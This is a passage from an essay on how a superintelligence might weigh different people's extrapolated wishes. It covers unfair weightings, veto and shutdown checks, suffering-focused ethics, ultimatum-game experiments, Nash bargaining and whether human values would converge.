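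The comparison is not very convincing, because a group's wishes combine those of its members, including Cleo and everyone who loves her, while Gregg's wishes don't combine those of his cells. A lack of control also doesn't make harm as likely as help. Hardly anyone in a large democracy has much influence over its laws, yet most people there are glad to be alive.

Still, the claim doesn't require harm to be likely. If a good result is worth 1 to Cleo and a hostile one −100, the gamble is worse than nothing for her if the chance of the hostile one is above 1 in 101. Cederborg finds a chance that high easy to believe, since the view that heretics deserve eternal torment has been common in many times and places. Whether he is right depends on the rule for weighing wishes as well as on the people. A 1% minority of fanatics might do very well in the parliament with the imaginary draw, but would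 almost certainly lose in an equally weighted sum with a sensible common scale.

These dangers mostly arise once people have learned to give a superintelligence the goals they intend. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that astronomical amounts of suffering are very unlikely before then. A reply to Cederborg's 2025 post adds that whoever builds such a machine would rather align it with their own goals than with everyone's. Cederborg hopes the reply is right that nobody will try to serve a whole group, though only the builders' wishes would then count, and some builders might be cruel.

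### Victims without a vote

The filter also doesn't protect minds that don't exist yet. Yudkowsky worried about them in 2004, when he asked what would happen if only 20% of people turned out to be nice even after extrapolation. The other 80% wouldn't vote to hurt themselves, but they might pass a rule letting anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Among the voters, the rule would hurt only the 20% who cared about those minds.

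Suppose eight of ten voters would each gain 2 from the rule, and the other two would each lose 3 because it appals them. With equal weights, the sum is 16 − 6 = +10, so the rule passes. If the rule leads to the creation of one mind with a utility of −1,000, the true total is −990. Cederborg's filter protects only the people whose wishes the system consults when it starts, so it wouldn't prevent this.

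The case also affects the survival position. Ada, Ben and Cleo could each have 10 in a future like this one, and it would still be worse than nothing because of the victims, who have no column in the table. The claim that a human future is better than an empty one whenever everyone is at zero or above is plausible only if "everyone" includes any minds that people create.

This is the "selfish bastards" problem. Arbital considers why the project's builders should give everyone else an equal say, and finds that the usual reasons fail here. Fairness to the selfish majority must be weighed against fairness to the people they would hurt. The builders wouldn't be betraying supporters, since by assumption the majority neither supported the project nor chose to let it proceed. They also have no reason to defer to the majority's judgement, because even after full reflection they would think it worse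 than their own. The parliament doesn't protect the victims either, if the majority enjoy ruling their private worlds enough to outbid the minority who object.

### Refusing to run it

Yudkowsky answered in 2004 that programmers may switch the system off but not steer it. He considered giving the switch to a *Last Judge*, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted future and say only yes or no.

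He was uneasy about this because it lets people in the past veto the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Many would be horrified by the abolition of slavery, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake. He thinks any good future will contain something that horrifies people today, so a judge who rejected everything shocking would rule out good futures along with bad ones.

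Arbital makes the same point about ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence, look at the future it would create and are dismayed to find no glorious deaths in battle. But if they refuse to look, a hidden fault in the machine may turn their world into paperclips. One of Arbital's suggestions is to have the judge view the future in a room with explosives that go off if the judge rejects it. The programmers would then learn only that it had been rejected, and couldn't use its details to design a future they liked better.

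In the later check, the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors vote on everyone's CEV, in place of the judge. This should help with the Greeks, who on reflection might see the point of a world without glorious deaths. When the system extrapolates everybody, it removes any worries they have about the check, so that they don't adjust their wishes to pass it.

If the contributors vote no, they vote again on a fallback that leaves out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If they vote no again, the system shuts down so that people can think again. Someone who is kind in most ways and ruthless in one would have only the ruthless part left out of the fallback. Arbital also defends the fallback as a kind of poetic justice. Suppose Alice complains that the contributors had no right to remove the part of her that would override everyone else without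 first getting her consent. That part of her sees nothing wrong with acting without other people's consent, so it has no grounds to object.

In the case of the tortured minds, the contributors would reject everyone's CEV. The fallback would then ignore the majority's willingness to hurt people they had created, but still count everything else the majority wanted.

### Whether the veto is an uneven weight

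The contributors' vote conflicts with the idea that programmers deserve no more influence than anyone else. Suppose Ada contributed to the project and Ben didn't. If Ada's volition is against running the system and Ben's is in favor, the system doesn't run. If they swapped votes, it would. The vote therefore fails the test of anonymity and is an uneven weighting. It is also uneven among the contributors, since Arbital weights them by contribution.

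However, contributors can use this extra influence only to stop a result, not to design one. The procedure can end in only three ways (everyone's CEV, the fallback or shutdown), so it gives contributors no more influence than the three tries that Yudkowsky allowed programmers in 2004.

More seriously, the veto protects only what the contributors care about. If Ada is the only contributor, she will approve (10, 1, −20), and Cleo gets no protection. Ada might also reject (−1, 8, 8), which is slightly worse than nothing for her but very good for the other two. The tortured minds are safe only if enough contributors would object on their behalf. Otherwise, the contributors could approve something terrible at the first vote.

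It matters a great deal that failure here means a shutdown, not extinction. Suppose a shutdown is equally likely to lead to the equal future or the empty one, so Ada, Ben and Cleo can each expect 3. If the contributors reject (10, 1, −20), Cleo goes from −20 to an expected 3. Even if they reject the uneven future, (10, 1, 1), Ben and Cleo gain, because 3 is more than 1. If rejection meant certain extinction, rejecting the uneven future would leave Ben and Cleo each worse off by 1.

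Yet the procedure makes the contributors ignore all this and judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. They would therefore probably allow (10, 1, 1) even when a shutdown offered everyone except Ada something better. The benefit is that they couldn't keep refusing tolerable futures until they got one that suited them. This restriction also helps compare an uneven future with an empty one, because the contributors have to decide where "too horrible" begins without treating a rethink as the alternative.

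The switch may also fail. Cederborg imagines a well-meaning designer named Bill who believes in building an AI that maximises suffering. Giving Bill a button that lets him start again wouldn't make his project acceptable, because nobody could be sure the button would work. The comparison is extreme, but it shows why an off switch is no substitute for choosing a better aggregation from the start.

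### If suffering counts for more than happiness

So far, a person's zero point has been where that person would put it on reflection. The views known as *suffering-focused ethics* give special importance to preventing suffering, and some give it absolute priority. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor (2016) point out in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that human survival doesn't guarantee a good future. They argue that people who focus on preventing suffering should concentrate on the risk that space colonisation, by humans or by AI, will produce suffering on a cosmic scale.

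On such a view, the empty future can be better than one that everyone in it would choose. Suppose the utilities in the table consist only of happiness minus suffering. In the uneven future, Ada's 10 is 12 of happiness minus 2 of suffering, while Ben and Cleo each have 4 minus 3. In the equal future, each person has 8 minus 2. If each unit of suffering counts *m* times as much as a unit of happiness, the values are

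uneven: 20 − 8*m*

equal: 24 − 6*m*

The empty future is better than the uneven one if *m* is above 2.5, and better than the equal one if *m* is above 4. If preventing suffering has absolute priority, a single toothache makes any future worse than nothing. So this isn't really an objection to unfair weights, which matter here only if they cause more suffering. On a strong enough version of the view, even a perfectly fair future is worse than nothing.

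In the best-known reply, the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that if reducing suffering were all that mattered, a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly ought to do it. Many people take this as a refutation. Someone with a suffering-focused view could answer that other moral rules forbid killing, but would still have to say that the empty future is the better outcome.

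A more relevant reply is that Ben has already taken his own suffering into account. He knows about the 3 units and, on full reflection, still prefers his life to nothing. With an *m* of 2, his life has a value of 4 − 6 = −2, so accepting the view means overruling his judgment about whether his own life is worth having. That is hard to reconcile with acting on people's extrapolated volitions.

A more modest version accepts each person's verdict on their own life and gives extra weight, *m*, only to lives below zero. It is easier to defend, because Ada's happiness doesn't compensate Cleo for being miserable. It values (10, 1, −2) at 11 − 2*m*, which is below zero if *m* is more than 5.5. For (10, 1, −0.1), *m* must exceed 110. The uneven future is worth more than the empty one whatever *m* is, since nobody in it is below zero.

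## Refusing an unfair weighting in order to prevent it

Even if Ben thinks the uneven future, (10, 1, 1), is better than the empty one, he may want Ada to expect him to refuse it, so that she offers the equal future instead. He hopes he will never have to refuse.

Economists have studied a miniature version of this situation for more than forty years.

### The ultimatum game

In the *ultimatum game*, an experimenter gives two people a sum of money, say $10. One of them, the proposer, suggests how to divide it. If the other, the responder, accepts, each gets the suggested amount; otherwise both get nothing. In the standard version they play once, without knowing who the other player is. A responder who cares only about money will accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this will offer as little as possible.

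People don't play like that. In the first experiment, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published in 1982, pairs of players divided between 4 and 10 German marks. Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics* that the average offer was 37% of the money, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. When the participants played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

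*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% and responders rejected 16% of offers. The rejection rate is fairly low because most offers are fairly generous. The Arbital page *Ultimatum game* cites a paper that reported acceptance rates by offer size. The last column of the table shows the acceptance rate multiplied by what the proposer would keep.

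| Offer out of $10 | Responders who accept | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

So a selfish proposer facing these responders would earn the most by offering half. Responders who reject low offers make them less profitable than fair ones, although they get nothing when they do. Participants who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check a tempting first answer, were more lenient and accepted $4 offers 92% of the time. A proposer would therefore gain $5.52 on average by offering them $4, but only $4.95 by offering $5.

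Responders also care about what else the proposer could have done. They are far more likely to accept $2 if the rules prevent the proposer from offering more. Someone who only disliked unequal results would have no reason to make that distinction.

### Higher stakes and other societies

The median amount in the experiments Oosterbeek and colleagues collected was $10, so a responder who rejects an offer of a fifth gives up only $2. To find out what happens when rejection is expensive, some researchers ran the game in poorer countries, where their money went further. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, varied the amount by a factor of 25 in Slovakia and found that responders rejected less often when more was at stake. Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, used amounts up to three times the average participant's monthly spending in Indonesia.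 Her responders also became more willing to accept a given percentage, though even then, not everyone played as pure self-interest predicts.

Few proposers make very low offers, so it is hard to study how people respond to them. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues therefore designed the game in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) to nudge proposers towards unfair offers. They ran it in Indian villages and varied the stakes by a factor of 1,000, up to roughly a year's income. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), a blog post about the experiment, responders still rejected more than a quarter of the offers when about a month's income was at stake. With a year's income at stake, they rejected only one of 24 offers. Proposers also offered a smaller percentage each time the stakes went up.

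Twenty-four offers is a small sample, but most people would expect the result. Andersen and colleagues say that many of us might reject 1% of ten dollars, and ask how many would reject 1% of ten million.

Willingness to reject offers also varies between societies. In *In Search of Homo Economicus*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001) reported on games played for a day or two's wages in small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. More than three quarters of the Machiguenga offers were below 30%, yet responders rejected only one. The Hadza of Tanzania rejected 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half nearly as often as low ones, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to the giver.

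In a later round of experiments, reported in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), Henrich, McElreath and colleagues had responders decide in advance which offers they would reject. Overall, 56.5% rejected an offer of 10%, but the share was below 15% in five of the fifteen populations and above 60% in four others. In eight populations, a proposer who only wanted money would have done best by offering 10%. The threat of rejection would therefore have deterred a greedy proposer from making a low offer in some places, but hardly at all in others.

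### Losing ten dollars and losing everything

Many people will give up some money rather than take an unfair share of it, but this is weak evidence about whether they would give up the future. A responder who rejects $2 goes home to the same life as before. Even a villager who rejects a fifth of a year's income still has a family and a house. If Ben refuses the uneven future, he loses everything it would have held for him.

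Money also differs from utility. A responder who rejects $2 may find the offer so insulting that she would be less happy with the money than without it. Her utility from the offer is then below zero, and she is choosing what she prefers. Ben's utility of 1 already accounts for any insult he would feel on reflection. So the experiments don't show that people reject things they consider better than nothing. Some responders may reject low offers out of a habit of standing up to unfair treatment, which is useful in daily life because people meet again. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues similarly suggest that people faced with a strange game look for a familiar situation it resembles and act as they would there.

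Finally, rejections become rarer as the stakes rise, and nobody has run the experiment with stakes anywhere near those of a decision about the whole future.

### Nash's solution and the disagreement point

Ben's power over Ada depends on what each of them gets if he says no. In 1950, Nash worked out how this affects two people who can bargain freely, so that neither has to take or leave a single offer. He listed conditions that a reasonable deal should meet. There should be no other deal that both would like better, and people in identical positions should get the same. The deal should not depend on the units used to measure anybody's utility, or on the presence of options that nobody would choose anyway. He proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is the one from the example of the trolls, which maximises the product of the gains over the disagreement point.

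Suppose a superintelligence can produce 12 units of something that Ada and Ben both want, and each unit adds 1 to the utility of whoever gets it. If they both get 0 without a deal and Ada's share is *x*, Nash's rule maximises

*x*(12 − *x*)

which is greatest when *x* is 6, so they share equally. Now suppose Ada could get 4 without Ben's help. The rule then maximises

(*x* − 4)(12 − *x*)

which is greatest when *x* is 8. Ada keeps the 4 she could have had anyway, and they split the other 8 equally.

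Ada can do just as well by making disagreement worse for Ben. If failing to reach a deal would leave her at 0 and him at −4, the product is *x*(16 − *x*), and she again gets 8. The trolls who threatened hell in the random-dictator bargain gained in the same way.

Nash's rule has one big advantage over an equally weighted sum because it needs no common scale. If somebody multiplies all of Ada's utilities by 5, every product becomes five times as large and the same deal wins. But the rule takes the disagreement point as given, however unfair it is, so Ben's refusal is a serious threat only if Ada needs him to launch the machine. If she could launch it alone, giving herself 10 and Ben 1, only one unit would be left to bargain over and Ben would end up with 1.5.

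### Refusing some of the time

The simplest policy for Ben is to refuse anything less than a fair share. But people rarely agree exactly on what is fair. If Ben thinks he should get $5 out of $10 and Ada honestly thinks he should get $4.99, they both get nothing.

Yudkowsky suggested a way around this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). He imagines two players who can read each other's decision procedures. Each gets 12 if they cooperate fully and 8 if they don't cooperate at all. One player demands a deal that gives her 14 and the other 9. Yudkowsky thinks the second player should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because anyone who could foresee that he would accept 9 would never offer him more.

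Suppose instead that she sincerely believes the fair result is 13 for her and 11 for him. He should refuse that as well, but he can agree to a deal that gives her 11 and him 10. She gets less than the 12 she would get from the deal he considers fair, so she gains nothing by insisting on her own standard. Both still do better than 8. Yudkowsky's general rule is to accept less than a fair share only when the other side also gets less than its fair share.

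A responder in the ultimatum game can't propose a deal like that, but she can get a similar effect by accepting unfair offers only some of the time, which *Ultimatum game* describes as another suggestion of Yudkowsky's. If a fair share is 5 out of 10 and the proposer wants to keep 8, the responder should accept with a probability just under 5/8, or 62.5%. If she accepts with a probability of 60%, the proposer expects 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, which is less than the 5 he would have had from a fair offer. She expects 1.2, whereas a policy of always refusing would give her nothing. If the proposer wants to keep only 6, she can accept 83% of the time. He then expects 4.98 and she expects 3.32. Under this policy, the proposer never does better on average by asking for more than a fair share, and the two players lose little when they disagree only slightly about what is fair.

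The responders in the table were much harsher, accepting $2 only 27% of the time. *Ultimatum game* suggests that this could be sensible if some other people accept almost anything. Suppose most responders accept $3 with a probability of 70%, so a proposer who offers it expects $4.90 from them. If more than one responder in 14 instead accepts it with a probability of 90%, offering $3 earns the proposer more on average than offering $5. Ben has the same problem if Ada can look for a more compliant partner.

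In the three-person example, Ada gets 10 from the uneven future and 6 from the equal one, so her chance of getting the uneven future must be just under 60%. At 59%, she expects 5.9, and Ben and Cleo expect 0.59 each. If Ben and Cleo each have a veto and decide separately, accepting 59% of the time is too strict, because both would accept only 35% of the time. They should each accept about 77% of the time, or decide together. With billions of people, coordination would matter much more. One commenter on the 2013 post asked how the idea would work with more than two players. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later attempt to formalise and generalise the idea, gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

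### When refusal pays

Ben's policy is worthwhile only if it prevents enough unfair attempts to make up for the times when he has to carry it out. Let the equal future be worth 18, the uneven one 12 and the empty one 0, as in the totals from the first example. Suppose Ada would try to impose the uneven weighting with probability *q* if she knew Ben would accept, and with probability *r* if she knew he would refuse. Whenever she doesn't try, she offers the equal future. The expected values are

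accept: 18 − 6*q*

refuse: 18 − 18*r*

Refusing is better if 18*r* is less than 6*q*, that is, if *r* is less than a third of *q*. A known policy of refusal is therefore better only if it cuts the chance of an unfair attempt to less than a third of what it would otherwise be. If the chance would otherwise be 60%, accepting is worth 14.4. Refusing is worth 16.2 if it cuts the chance to 10%, but only 12.6 if it cuts it to 30%.

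Refusing is harder to justify when the proposal is less unfair. If the unfair future were worth 17, each attempt would reduce the value of the future by 1 if Ben accepted and by 18 if he refused, so a policy of refusing would have to cut attempts to less than one eighteenth of what they would be if he accepted. For the exclusive future, which is worth 10, the limit is four ninths. The hostile future is worth less than nothing, so refusing it is better even if it deters nobody.

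Some attempts can't be deterred. The programmers may make a mistake they haven't noticed, or Ada may be a fanatic who would rather have nothing than share. If such cases make up a third or more of all unfair attempts, always refusing the uneven future can't do better than always accepting it, even if refusing prevents every other attempt. A policy of refusing only some of the time doesn't have to deter as many attempts. If Ben accepts 59% of the time, an attempt has an expected value of about 7.1 instead of 0, and the policy does better than always accepting if it cuts the chance of an attempt to below about 55% of what it was.

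All this counts a unit of utility equally, whoever gets it. Refusing looks much better from Ben's point of view. He loses 5 from an unfair attempt if he accepts and 6 if he refuses, so he gains from a policy of refusing if it cuts the chance of such an attempt to below five sixths of what it was. Suppose refusing would cut the chance from 60% to 40%. Ben's expected utility rises from 3 to 3.6, but the expected total falls from 14.4 to 10.8 because Ada loses so much. Someone who cares more about the worse off might side with Ben, but someone who only adds up utilities would tell him to accept.

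### Whether Ada would believe Ben

Suppose Ben announces his policy and Ada tries to impose the uneven weighting anyway. He would then lose 1 by refusing and prevent nothing. If Ada foresees this, she may not believe him, and she has some reason not to, since the Indian villagers accepted 23 of the 24 offers at the highest stakes. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account of rational choice, also supports the prediction that he will accept. It recommends whatever act has the best consequences from now on, and once Ada has made the offer, that act is accepting.

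In ordinary life, refusing an offer can lead to a better one later. A trade union that endures a long strike may get a better offer the following year. But if a superintelligence settles the future for good, no later offer can follow. People also couldn't learn from seeing how others choose. In Slonim and Roth's experiment, proposers gradually lowered their offers at high stakes, probably because they noticed that responders rejected less often, but there will be no repeated decisions about refusing the whole future for anyone to observe.

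Ben could try to make it impossible for himself to back down. Suppose he holds half of the launch code and puts it in a device that erases it unless everyone's weight is equal. Ada then only needs to believe that the device works, not that Ben is stubborn. But the device might also erase the code because it is faulty or measures the weights wrongly. Ada could also commit herself, by building a machine that will run only with her weights. If Ben then switches on his device without knowing this, it will erase his half of the code, and together they will have destroyed the future.

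*Logical decision theory* gives a different reply. According to this family of theories, which Yudkowsky helped develop, one should follow the rule for making decisions that gives the best results, taking into account that other people may predict which rule one follows. In a well-known case of Parfit's, a man is dying of thirst in the desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers to take him to town if he promises to pay on arrival. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing. But the driver will leave him to die if he can tell that the man wouldn't pay, so the man survives if his rule is to pay in such cases. In the same way, Ben can say that he refuses because people whose rule is to refuse unfair offers receive fair ones.

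This reply is reasonable if Ada can predict what Ben will do, as she might if the system had already extrapolated his volition, which would also reveal whether he was bluffing. The better her predictions, the less often he has to refuse. If she is never wrong and wants the best result for herself, she will never propose the uneven future to someone who would refuse it. Ben therefore receives an unfair offer only if Ada misjudged him or his refusal made no difference to her. Refusing then destroys the future, and his only justification is that the same rule would have prevented unfairness in other cases. Whether it prevents enough unfairness to justify refusing depends on the one-third condition.

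If nobody chose the weighting in response to Ben's policy, even this theory gives him no reason to refuse. *Ultimatum game* gives the example of a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain, which nobody should turn down. An uneven weighting caused by an accidental bug would be similar, as long as nobody could plant such a bug and pass it off as an accident.

Another difficulty is that the same reasoning can support demanding more than a fair share. According to *Ultimatum game*, if a proposer who follows causal decision theory can predict a responder who follows logical decision theory, the responder does best with a rule of rejecting anything below $9, because the proposer will foresee this and reluctantly offer $9. If both players reason this way, each wants to commit first, and nobody has derived a formal solution. Yudkowsky informally answers that neither side should reward excessive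 demands. A proposer who meets a robot designed to reject anything below $9 should offer it $9 no more than 55% of the time, so that its designers gain nothing by building it that way.

### Honest disagreement

Refusing some of the time works well when the occasional loss is small, but it is much more dangerous when each refusal destroys the whole future. Suppose Ada honestly believes that her work entitles her to 6 out of 10, and Ben thinks a fair share is 5 each. Under Yudkowsky's rule, Ben refuses slightly more than one time in six. Most people would consider that an appalling risk over such a small disagreement. Disagreements of this size seem likely, given how many standards of fairness people can sincerely hold.

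Some waste may be unavoidable. *Ultimatum game* mentions a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining solution can both always avoid waste and give people no incentive to lie about their utilities. But the waste doesn't have to be a risk of losing everything. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post suggests giving each person the share that the other person thinks they should fairly get. Ada would get the 5 that Ben thinks she should have, Ben would get the 4 that Ada thinks he should have, and one unit would go unused.

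Ada can't raise her own share under this scheme, but she can cut Ben's without losing anything herself. If she is even slightly spiteful, she may claim to believe that he deserves nothing. Another commenter therefore prefers Yudkowsky's version, in which each step away from what Ben considers fair also leaves Ada with less. His 2013 rule allows such deals without a lottery. If Ada insists on leaving Ben only 2 out of 10, he could agree on condition that she keeps only 4.9 and the remaining 3.1 goes unused. Ada still gains nothing by being greedy, and Ben gets 2 for certain instead of an expected 1.2. But Ada would have to agree to the condition, and they would need a way to ensure that she never takes the unused part.

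### People who made no offer

In the ultimatum game, a rejection harms only the two players. If Ben refuses the uneven future, Cleo loses 1 as well, although she proposed nothing and may have begged him to accept. Children also lose their futures, and people who would have been born later never live. Nuclear deterrence faces a similar objection, because retaliation kills people who had no say in the attack.

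Ben can reply that deterrence also protects Cleo. She loses as much as he does from an unfair attempt, so she too gains from the policy if it lowers the chance of an attempt to below five sixths. She might well agree to it in advance, but other bystanders might not. Suppose Ada has a son, Dan, who would get 6 in both the equal future and the uneven one. Dan gains nothing from deterrence and loses 6 each time Ben refuses.

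It would be better to deter Ada with a penalty that falls on her. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues also ran a game in which an onlooker could punish a player who divided money unfairly. The onlooker paid a tenth of the stake to take three tenths of it from the unfair player, but the victim kept whatever he had received. Two thirds of the onlookers were willing to pay when the victim had received nothing.

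If Ben could reduce Ada's 10 to 5.9 while he and Cleo kept 1 each, Ada would have no reason to prefer the uneven weighting. If deterrence failed, the future would be worth 7.9, and the policy would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of an unfair attempt to below about 59% of what it was. Only Ada would be worse off than if Ben had accepted the uneven weighting. But Ben may only be able to help or refuse to help, in which case he can't threaten Ada without also threatening Cleo and Dan.

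## How much value an uneven weighting loses

Whether Ben should refuse the uneven future depends partly on how much worse it is than the equal one. The totals used so far, 12 and 18, were invented, and the real difference could be tiny or enormous. Its size depends on whether people want the same things, and on whether satisfying one person leaves enough for everyone else.

### Dividing 100 units

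Suppose a superintelligence has 100 units of resources to divide among Ada, Ben and Cleo, whose weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Each of them cares only about their own share, and each person's utility is the square root of that share, so 4 units give a utility of 2 and it takes 16 units to reach 4. If the shares are *a*, *b* and *c*, the system maximises

0.8√*a* + 0.1√*b* + 0.1√*c*

An extra unit adds about 1/(2√*x*) to the utility of someone who already has *x*. The system moves resources until one more unit would add the same weighted utility whoever received it, which happens when the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. Ada's weight is 8 times Ben's, so she gets 64 times as much. She ends up with about 97 units, and Ben and Cleo get about 1.5 each. The total utility is 12.3, compared with 17.3 with equal shares.

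Now suppose utility is linear, so each person's utility equals the number of units they have. A unit adds 0.8 to the weighted sum if Ada gets it and 0.1 if Ben or Cleo does, so Ada gets all 100. She would still get all of them if her weight were 0.34 and the others' were 0.33 each. The unweighted total is 100, the same as with equal shares. Someone who only adds up utilities would therefore say nothing has been lost, even though Ben and Cleo have nothing.

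The table adds two cases in which people's wishes are easier to satisfy. In one, utility is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of units. In the other, each of a person's first 10 units adds 1 to their utility, and further units add nothing. The last column compares Ben's utility with what it would be under equal shares.

| How utility grows | Ada's units | Ben's units | Total, uneven weights | Total, equal shares | What Ben keeps |
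|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 10 units | at least 10 | at least 10 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Logarithm | 81.4 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 66% |
| Square root | 97.0 | 1.5 | 12.3 | 17.3 | 21% |
| Linear | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |

Ben's loss gets steadily worse down the table, but the loss in the total rises to 29% and then disappears. (The totals also assume a common scale, which is hard to find for real people.)

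Ben would often do better if 0.1 were his share of the resources instead of the weight of his wishes. He would then have 10 units in every case. With linear utility, he would otherwise get nothing. With square-root utility, the change would raise total utility from 12.3 to 15.3. So a rule that gives Ada 80% of the universe can leave Ben much better off than a rule that gives her 80% of the weight.

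Goodwill also helps, but how much depends on the same utility curves. Suppose Ada cares a quarter as much about what Ben and Cleo each get from their shares as about what she gets from her own. Her weight of 0.8 then adds 0.2 to each of theirs, so the system in effect uses weights of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3. With square roots, Ben's share rises from 1.5 units to 11. With linear utility it stays at zero, because 0.3 is less than 0.8. The system would have no reason to give Ben anything unless Ada cared about him at least seven eighths as much as about herself.

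### Wishes that run out

Many ordinary wishes are like the first row of the table. People want enough to eat, good health, a safe home and time with their friends, and a second galaxy would hardly help with any of these. Other wishes have no such limit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher Will MacAskill, gives several examples. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Someone else might collect galaxies for their own sake, or build more and more shrines to their own image. Unselfish wishes can be unlimited too. A total utilitarian wants the world to contain as much happiness as possible, so they can always use another galaxy.

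A few wishes conflict no matter how plentiful resources are. If Ada and Ben each want to have more galaxy-sized works of art than the other, at most one of them can get their wish.

Most people probably have wishes of both kinds. Suppose 1 unit is enough to give anyone an ordinary good life, which is worth 50 to them, and each further unit adds 1. Ben's weight is only 0.1, but his first unit still adds 5 to the weighted sum, more than the 0.8 it would add as one of Ada's spare units. So Ben and Cleo each get 1 unit and Ada gets 98. Ben's utility is 50, compared with about 82 if the shares were equal. He has a good life but none of the spare units, and with a weight of zero he wouldn't have the good life either.

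As people get richer, they satisfy their limited wishes and have more left for the others. Selfish wishes tend to be satisfied sooner than altruistic ones, so Ada might look after herself with a tiny part of her 98 units and spend the rest on other people. Forethought accepts that spare resources will go to whichever wishes are slowest to be satisfied, but points out that these may be wishes for shrines. It also looks at today's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. This is only weak evidence about people who own galaxies, but it gives little reason to count on Ada's generosity.

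### Reasons to expect agreement

So far the three people have been competing for the same units. If the same future is best for all of them, it will come out best under any set of positive weights, and uneven weights will lose no value. Some people think this is roughly our situation. A surprising number of readers of Forethought's early drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future, because under the right conditions the dictator would discover what is valuable and come to want it.

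One reason for optimism is that hatreds may mostly cancel out while the wishes of people who love everyone add up, as Yudkowsky hoped. He also expected extrapolation to remove many disagreements, because some come from factual mistakes or too little thought, and others from impulses that would matter less if people were more as they wish to be.

People can also be mistaken about their own values. A man may believe he opposes divorce on principle when his opposition really comes from a religious upbringing he has since rejected. If he noticed this, he might change his mind without anyone giving him new values. On this view, two people who argue about right and wrong are usually trying to answer the same question, and at least one of them is wrong. Even a psychopath might be asking that question if, knowing all the facts, he would choose to take a pill that gave him a conscience.

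However, uneven weights tend to weaken the argument about love and hatred, which is one of the reasons for thinking they would do little harm. Opposing hatreds cancel out only if they have similar force. If two equally large groups hate each other and one has eight times the weight, most of its hatred remains after the two are added together.

Yudkowsky thought humanity might not want anything coherent, and he ruled out forcing an answer in that case. He would let the system vary how far it extrapolates people and try one other order for the steps of the calculation. If that failed too, it should stop. So if people disagree badly enough, an evenly weighted CEV may produce no result, whereas a system that gives most of the weight to Ada's wishes will nearly always produce one.

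### Reasons to expect conflict

Nearly everybody values health and wealth, but Forethought argues that this is weak evidence of deeper agreement, because both are useful for almost any purpose. Two people might both want to cure diseases, one because she thinks only pleasure matters and the other because he thinks people should get what they want. Once technology has cured the diseases, she might want to turn people into something like undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy. He might think that worse than what they had before.

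Present agreement may also be partly the result of pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon church announced a revelation and the church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. If much of today's agreement came about this way, it might not last once people no longer need one another's approval.

Further reflection could make the differences larger. Forethought compares people to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

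Carlsmith makes a similar point with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality is a set of strict rules all say that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Alexander compares this to a stretch of railway in San Francisco and Oakland where several lines share a track, so it doesn't matter which train you catch. The lines later separate, as these moral views do when taken to extremes. Utilitarians might then recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious believers might recommend singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

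Even people who accept the same theory could come into conflict. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting into factions, each with a slightly different idea of perfect pleasure. Forethought calls such details "free parameters". The utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast number of possible experiences are best. If there are no objective moral facts, it is hard to see why everyone would reach the same answers on reflection. If there are, people are more likely to discover the same ones, but they might find the truth so strange that they don't want to act on it.

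Some people wouldn't act on the results of their own reflection. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after many years of moral thought you would rather spend the money on strangers. Most people would still buy the present. A system that follows extrapolated volitions could overrule that choice, but people who only had superintelligent advisers could still make it.

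Carlsmith says that nobody has yet defended the claim that humans would converge, which is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on it. But he and Yudkowsky are asking about different amounts of agreement. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to provide something like emergency first aid and then leave humanity to decide its own future. Under his provisional rules, the more precisely the system steers the future, the more agreement it needs. People may well agree about preventing deaths and disasters even if they would put distant galaxies to incompatible uses. An uneven weighting would then lose little value if the system stopped at first aid, but a great deal if it went on to arrange everything to suit whoever it favoured most.

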